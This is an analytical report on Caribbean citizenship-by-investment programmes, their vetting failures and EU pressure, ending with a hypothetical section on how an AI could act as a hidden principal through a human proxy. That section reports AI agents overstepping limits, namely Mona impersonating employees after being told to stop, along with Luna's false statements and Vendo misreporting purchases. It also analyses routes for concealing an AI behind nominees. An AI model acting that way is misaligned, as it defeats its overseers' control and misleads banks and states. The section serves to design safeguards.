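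Applications across the five states fell by 19 per cent in 2024, to 10,573. The drop was far larger in Grenada and in St Kitts, which had doubled its fees the year before. The pattern began to reverse in early 2025, after the common minimum price took effect. By the end of April, Antigua had received 78 applications and St Lucia 120, far below their pace in 2024, while Grenada and St Kitts were ahead of theirs. Buyers had probably hurried to apply before prices rose, and then had less reason to prefer the islands that had been cheaper. The pressure therefore seems to have changed which islands buyers chose, which is different from improving the checks on them.

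The pressure does not seem to have removed the financial incentive to approve applicants. St Kitts's income from sales fell sharply, but Dominica's was still nearly a third of GDP in 2025. The Commission published no figures on revocations, but on its newer passport figures, Dominica's 70 known revocations equal about one for every 700 passports. The promise to keep checking buyers has therefore achieved little, unless Dominica has revoked other citizenships without announcing it or very few of its buyers deserved to lose theirs.

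The EU's new law may also give Caribbean governments less reason to reform further. A government that spends heavily on vetting now faces the same ground for suspension as one that does not. The Commission can still reward better checks, because it decides when to act and has asked for stronger vetting in the meantime. But if it insists on closure in 2028 whatever the islands do, they will have little to gain in Europe from improving programmes they must soon end.

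### Who pays for the pressure

Skerrit has complained that the American restrictions affect Dominicans seeking medical treatment and education in the United States. These Dominicans neither sold nor bought citizenship, while many of the buyers have another passport they can use.

The EU could try to exempt native citizens at first, since its law allows the 12-month suspension to cover only some categories of people. If the Caribbean states marked the passports they sell, which Vanuatu did not, the Commission might be able to require visas only from buyers. This would still have to satisfy the EU's rules against discrimination, and the second stage of a suspension covers everyone.

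Closing the programmes would also cost the islands income, some far more than others. St Lucia earned EC$65 million (about US$24 million) last year, according to The Rio Times. Dominica, which has a much smaller population, earned almost ten times as much in 2025. Browne argues that the states cannot abandon the programmes without a workable alternative source of income (Caribbean News Digital's *Unión Europea exige a cinco naciones del Caribe eliminar los programas*). That is a reason to give Dominica more time or financial help, but it does not oblige Europe to admit buyers without a visa indefinitely, because Dominica is partly selling access that other countries provide.

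Another objection is that the United States also sells residence. Its EB-5 programme gives residence to foreigners who invest in American businesses. The Caribbean states, which had just agreed to turn Russians away, asked at the 2023 meeting for talks on how the United States handled Russian EB-5 applicants. Since 2025 Trump has also offered the Gold Card, which grants residence for a US$1 million payment to the government.

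Trump's stated objection is to citizenship that a buyer can obtain without living in the country and then use to get round another country's restrictions. A government that sells the Gold Card would struggle to object to every exchange of legal status for money, but the Gold Card differs from the citizenship Trump describes. Its holder gets the right to live in the United States, where American officials can watch and deport him, and does not get an American passport with which to enter Dominica. The comparison is more damaging on fairness, because Washington set its own terms for rich Russians while asking much poorer states to give up their fees.

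## Where the checks failed and how often

Some of the best-known passport scandals were not failures of screening. The table compares twelve cases, some covering several buyers. As before, "late" means nobody had the damaging fact on record when the state approved the buyer, and "missed" means it was on record but the screeners did not find it. "Overruled" means officials knew the fact and approved the buyer anyway.

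| Buyer, seller and year | What was wrong | When the information existed | Kind of failure | Who exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Iranians, St Kitts, by 2014 | On the US sanctions list | Unclear | Unclear | US Treasury | Canada required visas; St Kitts recalled passports |
| Ali Sadr, St Kitts, 2009 | Alleged sanctions evasion | After the grant | Late, if true | American prosecutors | Judge set aside the conviction and dismissed the charges |
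| Mutasem and Fayez Faouri, Dominica, 2010 | Convictions in Jordan | From 2011 | Late | Jordanian investigators | Prison sentences, under appeal in 2023 |
| Jho Low, Cyprus, 2015 | Alleged looting of 1MDB | Before the grant | Missed or overruled | Cypriot press | Cyprus revoked his citizenship in 2024 |
| Asadullah Khalid, Dominica, 2017 | Torture allegations, which he denies | From 2009 | Missed or overruled | OCCRP and partners | Dominica did not say whether it had acted |
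| Mehul Choksi, Antigua, 2017 | Alleged bank fraud, which he denies | From early 2018 | Late | Punjab National Bank | Revocation dispute; extradition case in Belgium |
| People on Interpol's lists, Vanuatu, by 2019 | Interpol listings | Before the grant | Missed or overruled | European Commission | EU ended visa-free travel |
| Atul and Rajesh Gupta, Vanuatu, 2019 | Alleged bribery | Before the grant | Overruled | OCCRP | Still citizens when OCCRP reported it |
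| Abolfazl Shamkhani, Dominica, 2020 | Hid his father's position, according to Dominica | At the grant, if he gave his original name | Nobody looked, or missed | Unclear | Dominica revoked his citizenship in 2026 |
| Semen Kuksov, Malta, 2022 | Money laundering | After the grant | Late | British authorities | Prison; Malta revoked his citizenship |
| Andrew Tate, Vanuatu, 2022 | Rape and trafficking investigation; he denies wrongdoing | Before the grant | Missed, or allowed by the rules | Intelligence Online and OCCRP | Vanuatu took no action |
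| Ten people convicted in Singapore, several sellers | Money laundering | Unclear | Unclear | Singapore police | Prison and confiscation |

In five of the twelve cases, damaging information existed before the grant. Low's is one of them because, as Surak notes, the embezzlement allegations had already emerged when he moved his €6 million to Cyprus. A press search should have found them before the cabinet approved him. In four cases the information emerged too late for any screener to find, and the other three lack a date or detail needed to judge them.

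In two newer cases, Daren Li bought St Kitts citizenship and Qian Zhimin reportedly travelled on a St Kitts passport, according to Abel (2026), in *Chinese Economic Citizens Put St. Kitts and Nevis' CBI Programme Under Renewed International Scrutiny*. American authorities accuse Li of laundering the proceeds of cryptocurrency scams, and in April 2026 the US State Department offered up to US$4 million for information leading to his arrest. A British court sentenced Qian to 11 years in prison over the proceeds of a fraud on more than 130,000 investors in China. Again, the dates on which they became citizens are missing, so outsiders cannot tell whether St Kitts could have known.

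Foreign authorities, journalists and a bank exposed nearly all the cases in the table. Sellers may also catch some bad applicants themselves, since a state that refuses one rarely announces it. Malta described one such refusal to FATF/OECD. Its financial intelligence unit received a report about a Maltese company that was brokering the sale of an oil rig and was run by someone with no experience of the industry. One of the foreign politicians involved in the sale was applying for Maltese citizenship while under investigation for corruption at home, and Malta rejected his application.

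### What agents, vetting firms and ministers gain

Authorised agents who earn commissions have a reason to file doubtful applications. Suppose an agent earns US$20,000 for each success, the fee that Henley & Partners once received from St Kitts, and thinks a doubtful client has an even chance of approval. Filing is then worth US$10,000 on average, less the cost of the paperwork. If the agent expects to earn another US$1 million from the licence, filing is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence over this client is greater than one in a hundred. The threat of losing a licence therefore deters such filings only if the regulator is reasonably likely to trace a bad buyer to the agent and revoke the licence.

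That threat weakens when a programme is about to close. On 26 November 2026 the government of St Kitts announced that it had agreed with the EU to end its programme by 1 January 2030 (St Kitts and Nevis Prime Minister's Office, *Saint Kitts and Nevis secures 2030 wind-down of its Citizenship by Investment Programme*, 2026). It will accept new applications until 31 January 2029. In the last months before that date, the same licence might be worth only US$100,000, so the agent would gain by filing unless the chance of losing it exceeded one in ten. The government has promised not to lower its prices or its due diligence standards, and the new regional regulator is supposed to monitor compliance.

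Some of the people who find buyers have no licence that could be revoked. The FATF and OECD report that agents working on commission subcontract to others around the world. Both also report that "concierge firms", which arrange services for rich clients, sometimes give up their official status to avoid a regulator, then send clients through agents who have kept theirs.

Vetting firms should be more neutral, because they are normally paid whether or not the government approves an applicant. But the government selling citizenship hires them and can choose another firm the next year. Surak warns that some governments appoint small firms that are vulnerable to bribery or collusion because they depend on a single programme for most of their income. Large firms have other clients and would lose more from a scandal.

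FATF/OECD suggest that governments sometimes give the same applicant to two firms and compare the results. The comparison can also be used to estimate how many problem applicants both firms miss. Suppose firms A and B separately check the same 1,000 applicants. A finds ten with serious problems, B finds eight, and four names are on both lists. B found four of A's ten, which suggests that it catches about 40 per cent of problem applicants. If its eight are 40 per cent of the total, there are about twenty problem applicants, six more than the fourteen the two firms named. The true number is probably higher, because firms search many of the same databases and so tend to miss the same people. Malta hired at least two firms for every applicant, so its agency should have had the reports it needed for this calculation.

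Ministers can approve a buyer whatever the firms find. Surak describes a "VIP track" that sometimes runs alongside an official programme and lets people with the right contacts avoid its procedures. Her example is Ali Reza Monfared, who she says became a citizen of Dominica a week after meeting the prime minister. The prime minister has denied the allegations. The FATF and OECD also warn that companies promoting a programme may fund politicians' election campaigns, including with donations from would-be buyers. A minister who owes his seat partly to such donations has a personal reason to approve buyers, in addition to the state's need for revenue.

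### Sales below the legal price

Some property developers have let buyers pay less than the legal minimum. A developer might declare that he sold a hotel share for US$200,000 while accepting much less, or lend the buyer part of the price. This defeats the check on the source of funds, because officials examine evidence for money that the buyer never paid or that the developer lent him. The developer and the agent also then have a reason to hide information from the citizenship unit.

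Dozens of firms had helped clients buy discounted shares in St Kitts and the other Caribbean countries, according to IMI Daily's *MSR Media Indicates its Lawsuit Over CBI Discounting Has Widened in Scope*. IMI Daily writes for the industry, so it had little reason to exaggerate. The Bank of Saint Lucia's *The Caribbean's CBI Purge* reports that in March 2025 Grenada rejected eight applications and began revoking one citizenship over illegal discounts, including US$100,000 loans from a developer.

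The most detailed allegations came from MSR Media, a group of companies run by the French film producer Philippe Martinez. MSR had joined the St Kitts programme as a developer in 2022, so it stood to lose sales to any rival that undercut the legal price. On 23 May 2024 it sued in a federal court in Florida under RICO, the American racketeering law, which lets private parties claim damages for a pattern of certain crimes. The defendants included the developer Caribbean Galaxy and its owner, Ying Jin; two former prime ministers of St Kitts, Denzil Douglas and Timothy Harris; the former head of its citizenship unit, Les Khan; and the head of St Lucia's unit, Mc Claude Emmanuel.

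MSR accused them of colluding in a racket around the two countries' programmes. It also claimed that a vetting firm had paid kickbacks to Jin over a prison that Galaxy was financing with buyers' money, and that Chinese money launderers had become citizens under false identities (IMI Daily's *MSR Case*). If these claims were true, the vetting itself would have been corrupt. MSR also published messages that it attributed to the attorney general of St Kitts. According to the messages, all developers were underselling and one had admitted receiving "50k on 200k" of shares (IMI Daily's *MSR Files RICO Suit Against Khan, Emmanuel, Harris, Galaxy in US*).

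Galaxy replied that it had always followed the law and had no business dealings with Martinez, whom it had already sued for defamation in St Kitts. Douglas called the claims "baseless, malicious, and deliberate attacks" on his reputation (IMI Daily's *Galaxy Denies MSR's Allegations*). Terrance Drew, the current prime minister of St Kitts, said that people claiming to represent Martinez had demanded between US$40 million and US$100 million to drop the case. He also said that Martinez had been to prison for fraud and should never have been in the programme (IMI Daily's *Saint Kitts PM Labels MSR's Martinez an Extortionist*). If he had, an earlier government failed to screen one of its own developers.

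MSR dropped the American case on 12 December 2024, before any defendant had filed an answer (MSR Media's *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal*, 2024). The dismissal was "without prejudice", so MSR could sue again. MSR blamed the defendants' claims of immunity and the cost of fighting them, and said it had given evidence to the American authorities. St Lucia's citizenship board said the case had no merit and that MSR had sought a last-minute settlement (IMI Daily's *St Lucia Claims MSR Launched Late Settlement Bid Before Dropping the Case*). Caribbean Focus (2025) reported that MSR also withdrew a case against the St Kitts government in March 2025, ending MSR's legal proceedings over the programme. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

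The St Kitts government rejected Martinez's demands, but it made underselling a crime, appointed a special prosecutor and in 2024 ordered new checks on every application that Galaxy had processed under the previous government (WIC News' *St Kitts and Nevis Vetting CBI Applications Processed by Caribbean Galaxy* (2024)). Drew has said that the prison project alone authorised "tens of thousands of citizenships", according to IMI Daily's *PM Drew Admits St Kitts Risked Losing EU Access*, though he has a political interest in blaming his predecessors. If his government published the results of the new checks, outsiders would learn more about these buyers than they did from the lawsuit.

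### Why exposed cases do not give a failure rate

The number of known bad buyers depends heavily on who has looked for them, so dividing it by the number of passports sold gives an unreliable failure rate. Cyprus's review of its old files, for example, may partly explain why it has revoked citizenship far more often than Malta. Someone who bought citizenship in 2010 has also had much longer to get caught than someone who bought it last year.

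Many of the cases that have come to light are not screening failures. Kuksov, for example, committed his crimes after Malta screened him, so his case should not count against the screeners. But leaving him out would understate the danger to other countries, which have to deal with him whether or not Malta could have foreseen his crimes.

The failure rate also depends on whether one counts applications or new citizens, and critics and governments can both choose the figure that suits them. Surak found that each main applicant brings 1.7 family members on average, so 100 approved applications create about 270 citizens. If two of the 100 main applicants were criminals and all the relatives were honest, the failure rate would be 2 per cent of applications but 0.7 per cent of new citizens.

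As Abel observes, the known criminal cases are a small fraction of the tens of thousands of people who have bought St Kitts citizenship, but we can infer little from this about the buyers whom nobody has investigated. Surak reported in February 2024 that no empirical study had produced a reasonable estimate of how many people with criminal backgrounds the programmes approve.

A government could estimate its failure rate by re-examining a random sample of its old files. If independent investigators reviewed 500 past approvals, using only information that existed at the time of each decision, and found five people whom the state should have refused, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 1 per cent. The true rate would probably lie between 0.3 and 2.3 per cent. St Kitts's new checks on Galaxy's clients cannot give such an estimate for the whole programme, because officials chose those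 files for being suspicious.

Drew has announced that everyone who bought St Kitts citizenship must provide biometric data or their passport will stop working. Fingerprints could reveal a buyer who holds passports under two names, but they will not show where the buyer's money came from.

### What a refusal rate can show

Refusal rates are easier to obtain, and a very low one can reveal a weak programme. If 200 of 10,000 applicants (2 per cent) should be refused, a programme that refuses 0.5 per cent turns away only 50 people. Even if every refusal is right, it catches a quarter of the unsuitable applicants and grants citizenship to the other 150. If ten of the 50 refusals are mistakes, it catches a fifth and approves 160.

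For any programme, the maximum share of unsuitable applicants it can catch is its refusal rate divided by the share of applicants who are unsuitable, up to 100 per cent. The table applies this formula to the hypothetical programme and to the 2024 refusal rates that the European Commission reported for Antigua and St Lucia.

| Refusal rate | Most it can catch if 0.5% are unsuitable | If 2% are unsuitable | If 5% are unsuitable |
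|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (hypothetical) | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| 1.7% (Antigua and Barbuda) | 100% | 85% | 34% |
| 5.3% (St Lucia) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody knows which refusal rate is right. If only one applicant in 200 is unsuitable, a programme that refuses 0.5 per cent could be screening perfectly. A high refusal rate doesn't prove good screening, since St Lucia could have refused 5.3 per cent of its applicants and still refused the wrong ones.

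The closer a refusal rate is to zero, the more strongly it suggests weak screening. By Vanuatu's first count, it had refused one application and approved about 4,000. Even if only one applicant in 200 was unsuitable, about 20 people should have been refused, and Vanuatu refused at most one of them. Its later refusal figures were much higher, and the industry's objection that earlier checks remove bad applicants before the final decision also applies here.

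### Are buyers checked more closely than other new citizens?

Critics of the programmes argue that even elaborate checks can fail. FATF/OECD, citing *European Getaway* (2018), a report by the campaign groups Transparency International and Global Witness, discuss three wealthy people with strong political links at home who became Maltese citizens in 2016. Malta had a four-tier due diligence process, but the case raised doubts about how much discretion its officials had. FATF/OECD write that Malta has since removed that discretion, although a minister still made the final decision under its 2020 rules.

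The industry replies that buyers undergo closer checks than most people who become citizens in other ways. Surak's research offers some support for this. She studied the market in 19 countries for nine years and spoke to more than 500 people, including officials, agents and staff at vetting firms. Many of them earn their living from the programmes, but her comparisons with other routes to citizenship do not depend only on what they told her.

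Several European countries give citizenship to descendants of emigrants after minimal checks. Italy has naturalised more than a million people this way. In Romania, reporters found that senior officials had approved thousands of applications with missing supplementary documents. In 2020 Bulgarian prosecutors accused officials of taking bribes of about €5,000 for false certificates of Bulgarian origin. Local media put the number of false certificates at 30 a week. Surak calculates that this would be more people in a year than Malta usually naturalised through investment.

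Governments also make private exceptions for rich people. According to Surak, Montenegro gave citizenship to Thaksin Shinawatra, a former Thai prime minister convicted of abuse of power, after he moved €15 million into a bank partly owned by the brother of Montenegro's prime minister. An applicant to a Caribbean programme would at least have to go through a vetting firm and a citizenship unit.

Checks were weak in much of the market. In 2021 Turkey's interior minister said the government was approving about 1,000 investor applications a month, which Surak puts at around half the world total. Turkey used no private vetting firms and asked only for a police certificate from wherever the applicant had lived during the previous 12 months. Cambodia did not require a certificate from the applicant's home country. Abbas's claim that nearly all citizenship programmes already have the safeguards that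 FATF/OECD recommend is hard to reconcile with these practices.

Even where buyers are checked better than other new citizens, they may not be safer as a group. Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.1 per cent of people claiming citizenship by ancestry are unsuitable and weak checks catch a tenth of them. Of 10,000 claimants, nine unsuitable people get through. If 2 per cent of buyers are unsuitable and much stronger checks catch three quarters of them, fifty get through out of 10,000. Programmes that offer a new nationality quickly to anyone with money could plausibly attract more criminals than a route that requires an ancestor from the country.

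The comparison with ordinary immigrants is weaker still, because officials can know less about a buyer even when his file is thicker. A vetting firm may examine a buyer's companies more thoroughly than an immigration office examines a nurse who has lived in the country for ten years. But the nurse has paid taxes, worked with colleagues and renewed permits during that time, so the state has had ten years to notice anything wrong.

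Surak is more persuasive when she questions how much harm the programmes do. She notes that FATF's recent reports on methods such as ransomware and trade-based money laundering did not find that criminals depended on laundered identities. Every country with an active programme now prints the holder's place of birth in its passports, which makes it harder to hide where a buyer came from. She therefore wants researchers to measure actual harm instead of listing possible risks. Dimitry Kochenov objects to Europe influencing how other states choose their citizens, and better data on criminals would not answer that objection.

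Closing the programmes would not stop every criminal from buying a nationality. Agents told Surak that they could get investors citizenship in countries without an official programme, sometimes by also paying an official, and that this was often cheaper and easier. They also said that citizenship obtained this way was less secure, because a later government might refuse to recognise it. Some of the buyers the programmes now approve would presumably take that risk, but others would not, because they are paying partly for a passport that the state will renew.

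## What a proxy's purchased citizenship gives a hidden principal

States grant citizenship to natural persons. An AI system cannot become a citizen of Dominica, because the application identifies a person by face, birth certificate and, increasingly, fingerprints. An AI could use a purchased citizenship only through a proxy, a person who holds it in his own name while secretly acting for another party, called the hidden principal. Here the hidden principal would be the AI.

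No publicly known case involves a hidden principal using a proxy's purchased citizenship, so the scenario is hypothetical. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a principal who stayed hidden would leave no case to report. People have hidden behind other applicants, such as the high-risk buyers who joined a spouse's application, but they wanted the passport for themselves. An AI cannot join an application or cross a border, so it would want a person who can do things it cannot.

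### AI agents that hire people and handle money

Parts of the scenario already exist. AI agents (programs that pursue a goal with little supervision) can advertise jobs to people on the website RentAHuman. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, the site had more than 11,000 advertisements in February 2026, and an agent helping to run a convention had paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

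Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 of the site's job advertisements and found that 99 had come through software channels instead of the ordinary web page. People can use those channels too, so the researchers could not rule out human operators. Half of the jobs paid US$25 or less per worker. Employers had filled either 0.8 or 2.4 per cent of the 12,049 places advertised, depending on which of the study's totals one uses. Workers had little chance of finding out who was hiring them, because the site labelled the advertiser as human in 300 of the 303 cases.

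Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets AI agents run small businesses, provides better evidence of actual hiring. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent called Luna US$100,000, a three-year shop lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired two full-time workers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that another agent, Mona, advertised on LinkedIn for the company's café in Stockholm, rejected some applicants and hired two baristas. But Andon Labs is the legal employer in both places and guarantees the workers' pay, so neither agent has employed anyone in its own right.

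Financial firms have also begun to let AI agents move money. Ant International has introduced a business account that agents can use within set permissions (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026). The American broker Robinhood plans to let an agent trade from a separate account that the customer funds, although customers approve each order by default (PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*, 2026). The account still belongs to a customer, so an AI can already spend money without its own legal identity if an account holder allows it.

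In all these examples, a person or company openly backs the agent. None shows an AI controlling money that nobody else legally owned, or hiring someone to conceal its part in a transaction.

Some behaviour in the trials is also relevant to the scenario. Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials in an employee's name, and did it again under a colleague's name after the company told it to stop. According to an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details.

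Other results are more reassuring. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Fortune journalists tested a third Andon Labs agent, Vendo. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter authorising a request. It also lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. A citizenship application takes months and requires consistent answers, so errors like these could make it fail. But the company's chief executive said that the agent works well when it has a single task, and newer models may be steadier than those of spring 2026, so it would be unwise to rely on such errors as a safeguard.

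### Travel

A proxy with a Caribbean passport can visit about 140 territories without a visa, according to Caribbean News Digital. The AI could send a person it had chosen there to inspect a building, attend a meeting or sign a document that must be signed in person.

An AI seldom needs its proxy to travel, because it can hire someone who already lives in the relevant country. The advertisements that Mehta and Deshkumar studied covered 46 countries. Visa-free travel is useful only if the same person has to appear in several places, for example because he is the sole director of a company that does business in each.

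Border officers check the proxy's passport, search databases for his name and may ask why he has come. These checks do not identify his principal if the proxy has a clean record and a plausible reason for the trip. Visa officers commonly ask who is paying for the journey, which comes closer to asking whom he is acting for. Withdrawing visa waivers therefore makes a bought passport less useful to a hidden principal as well as to ordinary buyers. Ireland, for example, now requires visas from citizens of St Kitts and Nevis, as Abel reported.

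Permission for short visits does not include the right to live or work in the country. Malta's former programme, which sold that right for the whole EU, would have been much more useful to someone who wanted a long-term representative in Europe.

### Banking

A proxy can open an account, receive payments and hold investments in his own name. This would let the principal use money it could not own or bank itself. This is a larger gain than travel, but the proxy's new nationality contributes little to it.

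A bank has to check its customer's identity and wealth, and also establish whether he is acting for somebody else. If a man with a modest career suddenly has several million dollars, he has to explain where they came from. As in the Singapore case, a second passport would not make his explanation more convincing.

A second nationality could help more when a bank is looking for links to a sanctioned country. American prosecutors alleged that Sadr used his to hide such links. But the passport would still show the proxy's birthplace, and buying citizenship would not remove his name from a sanctions list.

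The bank also sees the payments made after it opens the account. If they do not fit the customer's business, it should ask for an explanation, even if it does not know that an AI is involved. Someone who only passes on instructions may struggle to explain why he made a payment.

### Where beneficial ownership rules stop

If a proxy puts the money into a company, banks and many company registers ask who its beneficial owner is. The FATF's definition covers the person on whose behalf a transaction takes place as well as whoever ultimately owns or controls the company. Moody's, in *Beneficial ownership data and insights for identifying UBOs*, quotes a definition which adds that "only a natural person can be an ultimate beneficial owner".

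Suppose the proxy owns all the company's shares and is its only director, but an AI makes every decision. He enters his own name on the form. If he were secretly working for a drug trafficker, the form would be false, and investigators would have another person to find. But if the AI acts for no human, there may be no other natural person to enter, so the form could be correct and still not show that an AI runs the company.

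Under the FATF's fallback rule, a bank that cannot identify anyone who owns or controls a company records a senior manager instead. In this example, the senior manager is also the proxy, so the rule does not identify the hidden principal.

The Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025) examines a similar problem. It argues that a founder who has no technical knowledge and simply paid for an AI to run the company could not reasonably count as its beneficial owner on the basis of control. The law might still treat him as one because he owns the company. That would at least make somebody liable for what the company does, but it would not reveal how the company makes decisions.

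The group, which campaigns against financial secrecy, proposes adding a test of who benefits, as Colombia already does by considering the right to receive dividends. This test could expose a human who lets a proxy hold the shares and an AI run the business, but takes the profits himself. It would be less effective if the AI spent the profits on computing and staff, because nobody would receive more than a supplier's payment or a wage. The proposal depends on humans continuing to try to profit from companies that AI controls, which seems a reasonable assumption for now, since every published example of an AI-run business has a human owner.

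Some company registers would not even reveal the proxy. Many American states do not require limited liability companies to disclose their owners, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026).

### Legal identity

Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the law generally treats an AI as software or property. It has no legal personality, so it cannot own shares or bring a lawsuit. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) concludes that an AI without an owner could not set up a corporation under existing rules unless legal persons oversaw it. It might in theory create a limited liability company with no members, but only temporarily, and it is uncertain whether the company would remain lawful beyond a 90-day grace period.

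A proxy has what a hidden principal such as an AI lacks: a name and address to put on a company form, the ability to own property, and the right to be heard in court. Andres Knobel, who researches beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, describes how an AI could use a proxy in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an ACAMS Today article for specialists in financial crime. The AI could hire a nominee to open a company in person, which would leave one human involved in name only. Knobel presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim that it has happened.

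A proxy's most valuable service to a hidden principal is to own shares, sign leases and sue in the principal's place, but a Peruvian or an Indian can do all of this with the nationality he was born with. Buying another citizenship mainly gives him a second set of papers and the right to live in the selling state.

The Stockholm café shows that an AI lacks a national digital identity in daily business. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, Mona obtained a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that did not require BankID, the digital identity Swedes use to log in to banks and public services. The police returned the first application because Mona had sketched a street it had never seen. If the website had required BankID, Mona would have needed an employee who had one. A passport from Dominica would not have helped,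 because BankID depends on a Swedish personal identity number.

Citizenship can also protect someone from removal, as Choksi's long dispute with Antigua showed, but here it would protect only the proxy. His right to stay in Antigua would not stop a court there from freezing the company's money, or a court elsewhere from ordering the seizure of the computers on which the AI runs. A human principal could not use the proxy's citizenship to live in Antigua himself.

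### What the purchase adds

The value of the purchase depends on which passport the proxy already has. The table compares two proxies who each buy a Caribbean citizenship.

| | Proxy who is already an Irish citizen | Proxy whose nationality brings visa requirements or sanctions checks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Almost nothing | Short visits to the Schengen area without a visa, while the waiver lasts |
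| Banking | Nothing, and perhaps more questions | Possibly an easier first check, but the same questions about money and birthplace |
| Legal identity | The right to live in the selling state | The same right, and papers from a second state |

A single buyer can expect to pay about US$250,000, including fees. *Moving to Antigua and Barbuda 2026, Step by Step* (Williams, 2026) lists a starting price of US$230,000 in Antigua. That is more than twice what Luna received to open a shop. At RentAHuman's median price, US$250,000 would pay for 10,000 small jobs.

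A proxy who already has an Irish passport would gain nothing from the purchase. It would cost a great deal and put him through an interview, a vetting firm's investigation and questions about his money. Those checks are among the most likely ways for someone to discover the principal.

The second proxy gains more, but probably not enough to justify the price. If each visa application would cost him US$1,000 in fees, paperwork and lost time, the purchase would pay for itself after 250 trips. If there is also a one-in-four chance each year that he quits, somebody exposes him or the state revokes his citizenship, the arrangement would last about four years on average, and he would have to make more than 60 trips a year to break even.

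These figures are invented, and they leave out people who could not get a visa at any price or whom every bank refuses. A second nationality could be worth far more than US$250,000 to such people. But the sellers also exclude many of them, although the lists of barred nationalities differ between sellers and change often.

The principal could avoid the cost of buying citizenship by hiring a proxy who already has a widely accepted passport. The EU has about 450 million citizens, so such people are not scarce. Buying citizenship makes sense only if the principal insists on a particular person whose own passport is not widely accepted. A human principal may well insist, because he trusts only his brother or an old business partner. An AI that recruits strangers over the internet would probably have less reason to insist on one of them, unless he had proved unusually reliable.

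The value of a purchased citizenship also depends on other governments' policies. The Caribbean states risk losing visa-free travel to Europe if they keep selling citizenship, and the prime minister of St Kitts cited EU visa rules when he said his country would wind down its programme (The Rio Times' *St Kitts to Wind Down Citizenship Sales*, 2026). Closing the programmes may preserve visa-free travel for people who already hold passports, but buyers today cannot be sure of that.

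### Why the principal depends on the proxy

The proxy legally owns whatever is in his name. If he keeps the money, an AI principal cannot sue him, and a human principal could sue only by revealing himself and explaining the arrangement to a judge. The citizenship is even less secure, because nobody can transfer it. If the proxy resigns, he keeps it, and the principal has to pay for another one.

The proxy can also expose his principal if he is questioned. The Caribbean programmes interview every applicant, and a bank or the police may question him later. If he knows whom he works for, he can tell them, perhaps in return for a lighter sentence. If he does not know, he has less to reveal, but he will find it hard to explain why somebody gave him US$250,000 to become a citizen of Grenada, because people don't believably make such an expensive and personal purchase without knowing who is behind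 it.

What the proxy knows also affects his criminal liability. Krook relates this to the innocent agent principle, under which a person who unknowingly carries out part of someone else's crime is not guilty of it. He thinks the principle leaves a gap when an AI gives the instructions, since the AI cannot have criminal intent and the people who built or started it may not have foreseen what it would do. He proposes making both the AI's users and the people it hires strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. People would then have a strong reason to ask who was employing them. But the rule could also punish someone the AI had deceived, a serious objection when the worker is poor and the site describes every employer as human.

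Knobel observes in ACAMS Today that there is no jail for an AI, so the threat of punishment may not deter it. But the threat still works on the proxy, and deterring him may be enough, since the AI can't use the citizenship without his cooperation.

The state may be able to revoke the citizenship if it learns that the proxy concealed the arrangement. Few revocations are known, so he might reasonably think the risk is small until someone starts an investigation. Even if he loses the citizenship, he would normally keep his original nationality, his company and his bank account, and the authorities would need separate grounds to act against those.

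### Safeguards

A citizenship unit could start by asking every applicant whether he is acting for someone else. The form could ask whether anyone else supplied the money, whether he has agreed to use the citizenship on another party's instructions, and whether he expects payment for doing so. A dishonest proxy would lie, so the questions would seldom expose him immediately, but they would give the state a specific false statement to rely on if it later wanted to revoke his citizenship. Antigua apparently lacked such a statement in Choksi's case.

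Investigators should check the answers by tracing the money back to whoever earned it, even if the applicant received it lawfully as a gift, loan or salary. Malta partly did this by vetting outside funders. Such checks also depend on the agent who prepares the papers. In the undercover test in Cyprus, a licensed agent discussed helping a man he knew only through two visitors.

In-person interviews and fingerprints confirm that the applicant is real and is not using two names, but not that he makes his own decisions. Knobel proposes that countries suspend remote company formation and require a human, preferably a local resident, to appear in person whenever someone forms a company or its ownership changes. This rule has the same limit, because a hired nominee could satisfy it. It would still be useful, since the authorities would have met the nominee and could hold him responsible even if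 he never named his principal.

Banks could ask more directly whether an automated system operates the account and who set its instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that would help them check the answer. A firm dealing with an AI agent today may not know who the customer is, whether he authorised the agent or how far its authority extends. Each registered agent would carry a credential that links it to a legally responsible customer and sets out what it may do, and the firm could verify this on the spot. *How to Count AIs* suggests a new kind of company for AI agents, which would have to name its owners publicly.

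Both schemes would make honest use of AI agents easier to supervise. Neither would identify an AI that privately instructs a man who deals with the bank himself, because the bank would never interact with the AI. The schemes might still help indirectly, because if most legitimate businesses registered their agents, a customer who could not say who ran his company would look more suspicious.

Hiring sites could intervene before a proxy takes the job. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend telling workers whether an AI placed the advertisement. They also tested seven simple screening rules on their 303 advertisements. The rules flagged 52, only one of which they considered harmless. They wrote the rules after studying the same advertisements, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. An employer who knew the rules could also choose different words to avoid them.

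Checks on applicants also miss anyone who becomes a proxy later. A man might buy citizenship honestly with his own money in 2026 and start working for a hidden principal in 2030. The citizenship unit would have had nothing to find when he applied, and it has no routine reason to contact him again. His bank must keep its customer records up to date, so each review gives it another chance to ask who instructs him.
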